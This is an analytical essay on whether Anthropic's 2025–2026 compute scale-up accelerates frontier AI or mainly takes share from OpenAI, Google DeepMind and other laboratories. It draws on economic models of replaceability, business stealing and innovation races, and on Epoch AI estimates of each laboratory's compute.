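# Does Anthropic's growth speed up frontier AI, or only take share from its rivals?

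## What the question asks and how it could be answered

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, an American AI company, in 2021. It trains the Claude models and sells access to them. Anthropic works at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given date. Its chief rivals there are OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The company's leaders have long argued for caution, and in the autumn of 2026 they began to argue for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which Saini and Wang, reporting for Reuters, described as an effort to keep pace with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November the company took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators in a $3.4 billion deal,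 according to *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Few firms buy computing capacity, and the power to run it, on that scale.

These two lines of conduct are consistent if Anthropic's purchases do little to speed up the frontier, or if its size brings a benefit that justifies the speed-up. Amodei relies on the latter defence. In a second essay, he argued that a leading company can push its competitors harder towards safer practice, but he granted that "being ahead also accelerates the field" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). If Anthropic had stayed small, would the most capable systems have arrived years later, weeks later, or on the same day from another company?

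### Three counterfactuals

A counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. For Anthropic, "otherwise" can mean at least three things:

1. Nobody founds the company in 2021.
2. The company exists but stays at its early-2025 size.
3. Everything happens as it did, except that Anthropic has one gigawatt less computing capacity today.

Arguments about Anthropic often switch between these cases. Amodei's claim that his company could reduce the overall risk from AI, compared with a world in which it did not exist, is about the never-founded case, and about risk rather than pace. A reader could accept it and still think that the latest data centre only speeds up AI development. A reader could also think that the founding of Anthropic set off a race, but that by 2026 the race has so many well-funded entrants that it would run at the same speed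 whatever Anthropic bought.

The never-founded case is also nearly impossible to answer, because it requires guessing what the founders would have done inside OpenAI and what would have followed over five years. The question of whether Anthropic's growth speeds up the frontier concerns the other two cases, the early-2025 freeze and the missing gigawatt.

In the freeze scenario, Anthropic keeps training and selling models with roughly the hardware it had at the start of 2025, and everyone else is free to adjust. Chip makers can sell to other buyers, investors can fund other laboratories, and engineers can take other jobs. The degree to which others would have done the same work is called replaceability. It has to be estimated, because it would be a mistake either to remove Anthropic's data centres and leave everything else unchanged, or to assume that every chip and customer would have gone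 straight to OpenAI.

The missing gigawatt is the narrower case, and it matters to a board, investor or regulator deciding on a single contract. Its effect need not equal the effect of the freeze divided by the number of gigawatts. Rivals may have reacted once, when Anthropic became a serious competitor, and may barely notice one more data centre. The freeze would then have a large effect even though one missing gigawatt had almost none. Or chips and grid connections may become scarcer as everyone buys more, in which case Anthropic's later gigawatts would take more capacity from rivals than its earlier ones did.

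### Compute, and how much of it Anthropic has bought

Compute is the computing capacity that a laboratory uses to research, train and run its models. Laboratories use different chips, so the research organisation Epoch AI converts them to H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines a chip's H100e as its theoretical number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100 chip, 1,979 trillion. This measure leaves out memory, networking and idle time, so two fleets with the same H100e can do different amounts of useful work.

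Companies usually announce capacity in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power instead. OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 would supply about 1.5 million average American homes, based on the comparison in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). How much computing a gigawatt supports depends on the chips. With the specifications that Epoch AI uses, a gigawatt supports about 690,000 H100e with H100s and about 1.2 million H100e with Nvidia's newer GB200s. With Amazon's Trainium2, which probably made up around half of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, the figure is about 750,000. An announced gigawatt may refer to the computing equipment alone or to the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI allows for the whole site using 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as the equipment.

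Anthropic's scale-up, its growth in compute, revenue and releases from 2025 on, was steep by any of these units. Epoch AI's median estimates of its compute are 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, the baseline for the freeze, and 1.19 million a year later. By September 2026, the company had signed a further $517 billion of compute deals within eleven months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), a Russian report on that count, puts the capacity at 14.8 GW.

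Anthropic has signed contracts for much more computing capacity than it has running. It had perhaps 1.4 GW in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI takes that figure from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, and so gives it a wide margin of error. An April 2026 deal for several gigawatts of TPUs, Google's in-house AI chips, will not start to deliver until 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom*. Any effect the scale-up has had on the frontier so far has therefore come from a small part of the capacity reported in headlines. The rest will be hard to undo, because Reuters found that Anthropic must pay for about 80% of its planned spending whether or not it uses the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

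Anthropic's effect on the frontier also depends on how it uses its compute. Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model for users. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates from the company's prospectus that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Research and training advance the frontier directly, while inference advances it indirectly by earning money to buy more compute. These uses are hard to separate, because Anthropic manages its compute as one shared pool and its researchers use Claude in their own work. Nobody outside the company can know whether, with a gigawatt less, Anthropic would have cut research or service to customers, who already want more than it can supply.

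### Four ways the scale-up could change the pace

The most obvious way Anthropic's growth could speed up frontier AI is by increasing total frontier compute. Let $d$ be the displacement rate, the share of Anthropic's compute that rival frontier laboratories would have used had Anthropic not bought it. A purchase of $G$ gigawatts then adds $(1-d)G$ to the compute of all frontier laboratories. If $d$ is 0.7, an illustrative number, each gigawatt that Anthropic buys adds 0.3 GW. The added compute can come from hardware that nobody would otherwise have built, or from users outside the frontier, such as advertising systems and ordinary cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that most AI compute probably went to such users at the end of 2025. If $d$ is 1, Anthropic only takes share from its rivals, though it may use the hardware better or worse than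 they would have.

A competitive response is a change in a rival's spending, priorities or release dates that Anthropic's actions cause, and it can happen with no net addition of compute. For example, OpenAI might move staff from a side project to coding models, or cut a month of testing to get a release out. The commentator Zvi's main objection to Anthropic's strategy, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that by racing to superintelligence, the company induces others to race there too. The direction of the effect is less certain than he suggests, because a rival that loses customers to Claude also loses revenue it could have used to buy chips.

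Ideas and products also spread between competitors, which learn from published research, hire one another's staff and copy what sells. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a program that writes and runs software with limited supervision, and The Information reports that demand for it surprised even Anthropic. AI researchers now use such agents in their own work. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If Claude Code's success made such tools available everywhere a few months sooner, it sped up research at every laboratory, and a count of gigawatts would not capture this effect.

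Anthropic's restraint and policy work could instead slow the frontier. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first large stage of building a model) for its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed legislation, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* covered both. A delay at one laboratory slows the frontier only if that laboratory was about to advance it and no other does so instead, whereas a law would bind all developers. If growth makes Anthropic more likely to secure such a law, that growth could in principle slow the frontier on balance.

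The channels overlap, so the same effect is easy to count twice. If OpenAI orders an extra gigawatt of compute because it fears competition from Claude, that order is a competitive response, but it also appears in the figures for total compute.

### How to measure the pace of the frontier

The natural unit for an answer is time. Write $F(t)$ for the capability of the best existing model at date $t$, and $F_0(t)$ for the same quantity in the world where Anthropic stayed small. The delay is the $\Delta$ that satisfies

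$$F_0(t+\Delta)=F(t),$$

that is, how much longer the other world would have waited for the same capability. If Anthropic only takes share from its rivals and the other channels cancel out, $\Delta$ is zero. If restraint and policy dominate, it is negative. Small differences in speed add up slowly: a frontier that advanced 10% more slowly for two years would end about 2.7 months behind.

Measuring $F$ requires a scale that covers several years and many developers, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so even models with no benchmarks in common can be compared. A gap in points can then be converted to a gap in time. If the best score rose by 15 points a year, a shortfall of one point would mean a delay of 24 days. The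 conversion assumes that a point means the same thing at every level of the scale, and the index can miss abilities that the benchmarks do not cover.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that it completes half the time. Hours are easier to grasp than index points, but METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit. The time horizon is therefore most useful for the first year or so of the scale-up and of little use for the months when Anthropic grew fastest.

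### Why there is no clean test

Nobody can test this with an experiment, because there is only one Anthropic and one history. The large laboratories all watch each other, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Comparing progress before and after the scale-up does not work either, because too much else changed at the same time. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and he attributes this mainly to AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, at Anthropic and elsewhere. More compute leads to better models, but good models also led to more compute, because Anthropic bought much of its compute to meet higher demand for Claude than it had expected.

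The remaining evidence is indirect. Economic theory gives the conditions under which another competitor raises or lowers total research effort, but not the size of the effect, which depends on facts such as how readily chip makers can expand supply. Estimates of who uses how much compute set an upper limit on Anthropic's effect through compute, because they show how large it would be if Anthropic had displaced no other users. They do not show the displacement rate, which depends on who would have got the chips otherwise. Market data are better evidence of displacement, because prices, shortages and the origins of customers and capital help to show whether Anthropic drew on a fixed supply of chips, customers and capital or enlarged it.

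One method is to remove Anthropic's models from the capability record and see how long another developer took to reach each score. But this holds the rivals' release dates fixed, and those dates may themselves have depended on Anthropic. So rivals' behavior after Claude launches also matters. Timing alone is weak evidence that a rival was responding, because a laboratory prepares a release for months and two launches in one week may be a coincidence. Anthropic is also often the one responding, as with Opus 5.5, which the Reuters account presents as a reply to OpenAI.

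The closest thing to an experiment is a period when one lab holds back, because researchers can observe what its competitors do. But these periods last only weeks, and the lab chooses when they happen, presumably when waiting will do it little harm. Six weeks without a training run is weak evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had stayed small for two years.

Finally, insiders know things that outsiders have to estimate, such as why a rival moved a launch date, but they also have a stake in the answer. OpenAI's memo on Anthropic's capacity was written to persuade investors, and Amodei published his second essay five weeks after Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. His admission that being ahead accelerates the field runs against his company's interest, so it deserves more weight than his judgement in the same passage that Anthropic's record validates its strategy.

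## What economic theory predicts when one more laboratory scales up

In most economic models of a worker taking a job, a firm entering a market, or a company joining a patent race, the newcomer raises the total, but by less than its own contribution. The pace of frontier AI is a harder case because it depends on the best model at each date, not on the sum of everyone's work.

### Replaceability

Writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good, applied the idea of replaceability to careers. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations has not saved 100 extra lives if another surgeon would have performed most of them. In its extreme form, the argument implies that taking a job changes nothing, because somebody else would have taken it.

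O'Keeffe-O'Dononvan (2014), in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, tested this idea against ordinary supply and demand. One more applicant pushes the wage down slightly. Employers then hire slightly more people, while some other applicants look elsewhere, so the number of jobs rises by between zero and one. The rise is close to one where an employer hires everyone who meets its standard. Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* uses the same model, in which the outcome depends on how strongly supply and demand respond to price (their elasticities). In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), 80,000 Hours retreated from its earlier emphasis on replaceability, calling its importance highly uncertain and different from case to case.

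Anthropic is a buyer of compute, so the roles are reversed. Suppose that it orders another gigawatt. The price of compute rises until new supply, plus whatever other buyers give up, covers the order. Let $e_s$ be the percentage by which supply rises when the price rises by 1%, and $e_d$ the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases. New supply then covers a share $e_s/(e_s+e_d)$ of the order, and other buyers give up the rest. Only some of those buyers are frontier laboratories. If $f$ is the share of the lost compute that rival laboratories would have used, the displacement rate is

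$$d = f\,\frac{e_d}{e_s+e_d}.$$

With both elasticities equal to 1 and $f$ equal to 0.4, for example, $d$ is 0.2. If chip factories are full and supply cannot respond, $d$ rises to 0.4. It reaches 1 only if supply is fixed and rival laboratories are the only buyers who lose out. Rivals may well be the last to lose out, because a laboratory that expects a lot from its next model will pay more for chips than an ordinary cloud customer. But suppliers may ration chips through contracts and relationships instead of price, in which case the elasticities predict poorly which buyers get fewer chips.

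### Business stealing

*Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) defines a business-stealing effect as a fall in output per firm when the number of firms grows. Total output still rises in the paper's main model. The paper shows that too many firms tend to enter when they sell identical products above cost, because part of an entrant's gain comes from taking other firms' customers, which is not a gain to society.

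In their simplest example, each of $N$ firms chooses how much to produce and faces a straight-line demand curve. Each firm's output is proportional to $1/(N+1)$, so total output is proportional to $N/(N+1)$. Going from four firms to five raises the total from 4/5 to 5/6 of its upper limit, or by about 4%. The fifth firm produces 1/6 of that limit, but the total rises by only 1/30, so four fifths of its sales are taken from the other four firms. If the socially best number of firms in this market is three, seven enter. In a second, more extreme example, the firms act as a cartel and hold total output at the monopoly level however many of them there are, so an entrant takes all its business from the others.

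"Too many" is a judgement about welfare after subtracting the cost of setting up each firm, so a market can have too many firms and still produce more because of them. Mankiw and Whinston also find that product variety can reverse the result, because an entrant with a different product creates value that it doesn't capture as profit. An entrant can also increase its competitors' output. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) calls this business-enhancing competition and finds that it leads to too few firms. If Claude Code persuaded companies to pay for coding agents in general, OpenAI may have gained customers from it as well as lost them.

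Lost sales leave a rival with less money for research, but they may also give it more reason to innovate. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of this literature, defines the incentive to innovate as the difference between a firm's profit if it invests in research and its profit if it does not. A monopolist's new product would partly replace profit it already earns, so a firm whose current product earns little has less to lose by innovating. But this argument for competition works best when the inventor can keep others from using the invention. When rivals can develop the same thing independently, more competitors usually mean a smaller reward for each, and competition can reduce research. Gilbert concludes that many economic models make clear predictions, but no single prediction holds across all market and technological conditions.

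### Innovation races

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a race in which $n$ identical firms try to make the same discovery. Each firm pays an amount $x$ at the start. In return it gets a success rate $h(x)$, which is its chance per unit of time of making the discovery, provided that nobody has made it yet. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize. If the firms' chances are independent, their success rates add up, and the expected wait for the first success is

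$$\frac{1}{n\,h(x)}.$$

A single firm with a success rate of 0.25 a year needs four years on average to succeed. Two such firms produce a first success after two years on average, because either may succeed first. If the second firm discourages the first and both end up with a rate of only 0.2, the expected wait is two and a half years, still much less than four.

In Loury's model, as the number of firms grows, each has a smaller chance of winning and invests less, but the combined success rate still rises and the invention is expected sooner. The proof assumes a stable market, where if one firm spends a little more, the others cut back only a little.

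Lee and Wilde's (1980) reformulation, also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, makes most of a firm's cost a running cost that ends when somebody wins the race. With more rivals, the race is likely to end sooner, so spending at a higher rate adds less to a firm's total cost, and each firm spends more per month.

To illustrate the difference, suppose that a firm's success rate is proportional to the square root of its spending, and ignore discounting. Under Loury's assumptions, when a fifth firm joins four, each firm's success rate falls by about 8% and the expected wait for the innovation becomes 13% shorter. Under Lee and Wilde's, each firm's success rate rises by about 4% and the wait becomes 23% shorter. These numbers come from neither paper.

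AI laboratories have costs of both kinds. Anthropic must pay for most of its planned compute whether or not it uses it, which resembles the upfront payment in Loury's model. But the same data centre can serve one project after another, and a laboratory can move its chips from research to customers at any time. Neither model includes a shortage, so the fifth firm buys what it needs without taking anything from the other four, as if the displacement rate were zero.

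In these models, a firm also gains no lead from past work. Gilbert reviews races in which experience counts and firms compete hardest when they are close together. If discovery involves little luck, a firm that falls far enough behind gives up, and neither it nor an entrant that starts well behind affects the leader's pace. If luck plays a larger part, a follower may work harder to catch up while the leader relies on its accumulated knowledge. On this account, the early-2025 freeze would matter far more than one missing gigawatt if the freeze kept Anthropic out of contention.

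Aghion and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, showed how competition can both encourage and discourage innovation. When firms are level, tougher competition makes staying level less profitable, so they innovate to get ahead. But it also gives a firm that is behind less reason to catch up, because the firm would earn less once it did. As competition increases, innovation therefore rises and then falls, forming an inverted U. Barbos (2012), in *Information Acquisition and Innovation under Competitive Pressure*, derives the same shape from a different trade-off, in which a firm can wait to learn whether an idea will work but earns less with every competitor that invests first. Other economists have derived an upright U under different assumptions. We can't tell from the curve whether adding a particular laboratory raised or lowered innovation, especially since Aghion and colleagues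 measured competition by profit margins rather than the number of firms.

### Four laboratories or five

Now suppose the supply of compute is fixed. Four laboratories share a stock $K$ equally, and then five share the same stock equally. Each laboratory's progress rises with the square root of its compute, so four times the compute gives twice the progress. This is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened.

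If the laboratories' discoveries add up, the combined progress of $n$ laboratories is

$$n\sqrt{K/n}=\sqrt{nK}.$$

Five laboratories then make progress $\sqrt{5/4}=1.118$ times as fast as four, or about 12% faster, because returns diminish within each laboratory and smaller laboratories get more out of each chip. If only the leader counts and nobody shares anything, progress is $\sqrt{K/n}$, so going from four laboratories to five multiplies it by $\sqrt{4/5}=0.894$, which makes it about 11% slower. What took a year with four laboratories takes 10.7 months with five in the first case and 13.4 months in the second.

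Both cases have the same compute, displacement and returns, so the sign of the effect depends only on whether discoveries are assumed to add up. The table also shows the result if the fifth laboratory brings its own compute, equal to what each of the others already has.

| | Discoveries add up | Only the leader counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth laboratory takes all its compute from the other four ($d=1$) | 12% faster | 11% slower |
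| Fifth laboratory adds all its compute ($d=0$) | 25% faster | No change |

Most real cases lie between the two columns. Let $s$ be the share of each rival's discoveries that a laboratory can use, and assume that those discoveries do not overlap. Its progress is then proportional to

$$\bigl(1+s(n-1)\bigr)\sqrt{K/n}.$$

With a fixed stock of compute, the fifth laboratory speeds up progress if $s$ is above about 0.18 and slows it down if $s$ is lower. Fairly modest sharing of ideas is therefore enough to make the effect positive, even if the new laboratory takes all its compute from rivals. If laboratories mostly discover the same things at the same time, however, the useful share is smaller than the amount of copying suggests.

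The effect of another laboratory's growth also depends on how much progress comes from luck. In Loury's model of a research race, the firms share nothing and only the first success counts, yet their success rates add up. Growth therefore speeds up the frontier when the next advance is a single breakthrough that any laboratory might stumble on, but only takes share from rivals when progress is steady and depends on running the largest training run.

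The size of the result depends on the square root. If progress were proportional to compute, dividing the stock among five laboratories would make no difference when discoveries add up, and would slow the leader by 20% when they do not. The calculation also assumes that the five laboratories are equally skilled. If the newcomer gets more out of each chip than the others, it may lead without having more compute, and the frontier can speed up even in the right-hand column.

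### Race models built for AI

The patent-race models treat research as harmless. The best-known AI version is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes as a static race between developers who choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. In such a race, an additional competitor can speed up development without any additional compute if its presence makes the others give up precautions.

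Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, apply this trade-off to a fixed pool of resources. They find that dividing the pool among more firms raises total speed because the firms move resources from safety to speed, whereas the gain in the square-root example comes from diminishing returns. They also find that giving each firm more resources always brings forward the expected arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Anthropic's growth could speed up AI in both ways, by adding a serious contender and by giving an existing one more resources.

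Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how the pace of frontier AI changes with the number of laboratories. In the model, laboratories race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They compete for a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning it. Each laboratory has its own compute, which doubles every six months. It devotes 5% to safety, chooses how much to use to make its models more capable, and serves customers with the rest. A catastrophe at any laboratory would destroy the value of all of them.

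In Gan's model, two laboratories put 11% of their compute into capability research, and the race takes 27.7 months. With three, the share rises to 50% and the race takes 18 months. With four or five, the share hits its ceiling of 95% and the race takes 14.6 months. The laboratories speed up by taking compute away from customers, not by gaining more of it. They do this partly because each additional laboratory is another rival to win the prize from. Gan also assumes that the total danger at a given pace stays the same however many laboratories there are, so each one is responsible for less of it and has less reason to hold back.

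The second assumption is questionable, since a new laboratory is also a new place where something can go wrong. Gan therefore considers a version in which every laboratory carries a fixed risk. In that version, the incentive from the prize is strongest with three laboratories and weakens when a fourth joins, so each may put less into research. Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would choose to spend half their compute on research, so the figures in months are not forecasts. Training, research and internal use already took well over half of Anthropic's compute bill in early 2026, which leaves less room for the shift toward research that drives Gan's result.

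Fudenberg and Koh study how far competition pushes the frontier rather than how fast. Their two firms advance at the same fixed speed until they decide to stop, so a second firm can keep the frontier moving for longer but cannot speed it up. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Under competition, the technology advances at least as far as it would under a monopolist, because a more advanced rival makes further progress at least as valuable to the firm that is still going. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium.

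Several other models describe when a laboratory would wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that a winner-takes-all prize reduces the value of waiting so much that firms may deploy early even when they expect to lose by it. Sharing the prize weakens the incentive to deploy early. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms are more tempted to break an agreement to go slowly when the delay between building a model and releasing it is longer, because they can build a larger lead before a rival responds. Gan finds that rivals may react to one laboratory's restraint by slowing down or by speeding up. For small changes around an even race with three laboratories, they slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would have without it. With four laboratories, the prize must be worth more than eight times as much. In this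 model, a larger field makes competitors more likely to speed up when one laboratory holds back.

These models are not independent confirmation that more laboratories make the frontier advance faster. Many include only two players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for example, models two countries and lists a race with more players as future work. In the models where the number of players varies, the speed-up depends on what the modeller lets firms sacrifice, which is safety work for Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and service to customers for Gan. A laboratory that has already cut both to the minimum cannot speed up in either way.

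### What to look for in the data

Each model implies a different test of whether the scale-up added to progress. Some tests use quantities that outsiders can estimate, such as sales, while others need information that is mostly visible inside the company, such as how a rival divides its compute between research and customers.

| Model | Sign that the scale-up speeds up the frontier | Sign that it mainly takes share |
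|---|---|---|
| Supply and demand | Suppliers build more capacity in response to Anthropic's orders | Prices rise, capacity does not, and rival laboratories get less |
| Business stealing | Total AI sales rise by about as much as Anthropic's sales | Rivals lose about as much as Anthropic gains |
| Innovation races | Rivals maintain or increase their research | Rivals cut research by about as much as Anthropic adds |
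| Inverted U | Laboratories close to Anthropic invest more to get ahead | Trailing laboratories give up |
| Gan | Rivals move compute from customers to research | Rivals leave the division unchanged |

*Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* shows how economists can measure business stealing when they have enough markets to compare. It uses data from 135 American metropolitan areas to estimate how listening and revenue vary with the number of radio stations. If an additional station only drew listeners from the others, total listening would not rise. Frontier laboratories sell into largely the same world market, so researchers cannot make the same comparison for them.

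The square-root example also raises the question of how much laboratories learn from each other, and how quickly, which can't be answered from figures on compute and sales. When a capability appears at one company and then at its competitors within weeks, the competitors may have copied it, in which case the additional laboratory brought the capability forward for everyone. But they may all have been working on it already, in which case the additional laboratory may have changed nothing.

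### Where the models fit AI badly

A patent race ends when somebody wins, but AI laboratories compete over a series of models, and the company that comes second this month still has customers and may lead the next. In Gan's model, finishing first only improves the odds of winning the prize, but there is still just one race. When there are many smaller prizes, a laboratory has less reason to risk everything on being first. It also has to keep earning enough to stay in the race, which limits how much compute it can divert from serving customers.

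Fast imitation can speed up the frontier or slow it down, depending on how laboratories respond. In the square-root example, which holds the laboratories' effort fixed, sharing turns an 11% slowdown into a 12% speed-up. Gan lets effort change and finds that sharing slows the race. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its research added. The race would then take 69 months instead of 18. Actual imitation is partial and delayed, so the first laboratory keeps a head start for weeks or months while its rivals still learn something. Whether this speeds up the frontier depends on how much the head start is worth compared with how much the rivals learn, and none of these models measures either.

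Finally, compute is easier to transfer than the models allow. In Gan's model, each laboratory has its own chips, and in Loury's, firms cannot recover their initial spending. But a cloud company can rent the same chips to a different customer, and a laboratory with spare capacity may be able to transfer some of it.

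## Estimates of Anthropic's share of frontier compute

At the end of 2025, Anthropic probably used about a fifth of the compute of the five largest American frontier laboratories, and about 7% of all AI compute running worldwide. Both shares are based on estimates that Epoch AI published in September 2026. The five laboratories are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). For each, Epoch AI gives a median and an interval that it considers 90% likely to contain the true figure.

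| Laboratory | Median, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of the five | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% | Its own power disclosures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% | Google's chips, times a guessed share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
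| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% | Meta's chips, times a guessed share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% | Its known data centres |

The medians add up to 6.13 million H100e. If the medians for Anthropic's four rivals are right, Anthropic's share was 15% at the bottom of its interval and 26% at the top. If Anthropic's median is right instead, its share was 14% with all four rivals at the top of their intervals and 26% with all four at the bottom, though the four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

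Epoch AI estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million would have been running by then, and Anthropic's median share would be 7.4%, with an interval of 5% to 11%. If they take six months, 12 million would have been running, and the median share would be 10%.

Anthropic added most of its end-2025 compute during that year. If it had stayed at its end-2024 level of 209,000 H100e and nobody else had used the difference, the five laboratories would have had 16% less compute at the end of 2025 (11% to 23% across the interval for Anthropic's compute). The first year of the scale-up can have directly added at most this difference to their total. Under the earlier assumption that a laboratory's progress rises with the square root of its compute, and that discoveries add up across laboratories, the five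 would have been advancing about 12% more slowly. If only the leader's progress counts, the pace would have been the same, because OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic.

The five-laboratory total leaves out Chinese developers because Epoch AI so far knows the American industry better, according to its *AI Chip Users* (2026). Anthropic's share of all frontier compute was therefore somewhat below 19%, but probably not far below. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that more than 70% of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If Chinese laboratories had used, for illustration, a million H100e between them, Anthropic's share would have been 17%.

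### Where the figures come from

OpenAI is the only one of the five to have disclosed its power capacity over time. Epoch AI converts this capacity into a number of chips by assuming that OpenAI added Nvidia models in roughly the proportions Nvidia was selling them. As a check, it divides OpenAI's reported cloud bill by typical rental prices, which gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million estimated from power. DeepMind and Meta's laboratory are harder to estimate because their parent companies also use AI chips for advertising and other products, and Google rents many out. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind had 46% of Google's running chips (interval 32% to 67%) and that Meta's laboratory had about half of Meta's.

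For Anthropic, Epoch AI multiplies power by the computing capacity of an average megawatt in its fleet:

$$1{,}377\ \text{MW}\times 865\ \text{H100e per MW}\approx 1.19\ \text{million H100e}.$$

The second number is an average of 754 H100e per megawatt for Amazon's Trainium2 chips and 977 for all other chips, weighted by their shares of the fleet. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e.

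The power figure is less reliable because it comes from OpenAI's investor memo, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW and OpenAI at 1.9 GW. Quartz reported that OpenAI was arguing its rival was short of compute, so the 1.4 GW is more likely to be too low than too high.

Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic, part of Project Rainier, held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Anthropic is probably also the main user of an Amazon site in Mississippi with about 200,000. It also rented large numbers of Nvidia chips and Google TPUs, so a total of around a million H100e is plausible even without the memo.

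The comparison with OpenAI depends on how Epoch AI counts computing done by cloud companies. Customers can buy access to Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run the model in their own data centres. Anthropic pays for that computing and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI counts the computing as Anthropic's. When Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models before 2026, OpenAI took 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the computing, so Epoch AI leaves that computing out of OpenAI's total. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25% and would lower Anthropic's share of the five laboratories' combined computing to about 18%.

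The alternative is to exclude this compute for Anthropic too, since it may not be able to move those chips to research. Epoch AI estimates that it is roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute, based on its inference that cloud partners handled about $1 billion of Claude sales in 2025. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts the actual figure at about $2.16 billion, or 47% of sales. If compute use follows revenue, these sales took about 19% of Anthropic's compute. Excluding that compute, Anthropic's share of the five-laboratory total is about 16%.

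### Why the cloud bills suggest a smaller Anthropic

Measured by power, Anthropic's compute was 74% of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, but its reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's ($6.8 billion against $16.3 billion). Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have had less efficient chips, cheaper chips, or growth that came late in the year, or that the two companies' accounting may differ. Epoch AI's numbers allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap the first three can explain.

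Chip efficiency explains a little. Anthropic's fleet did less computing per megawatt, so 74% of OpenAI's power gave it 68% of OpenAI's H100e.

Timing also explains a little of the difference between the spending and power figures. Spending covers the whole year, whereas the power figures describe its last day, and Anthropic started the year further behind. If both fleets grew at a steady percentage rate through 2025, Anthropic's averaged about 564,000 H100e, or 63% of the other's 900,000. Anthropic's growth could have come later in the year than this assumes, but there is no sign of that in its spending. According to Tom's Hardware, the company's compute and infrastructure cost $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, which leaves about two thirds of the year's $6.8 billion for the second half. Steady growth at constant prices would have put 70% there.

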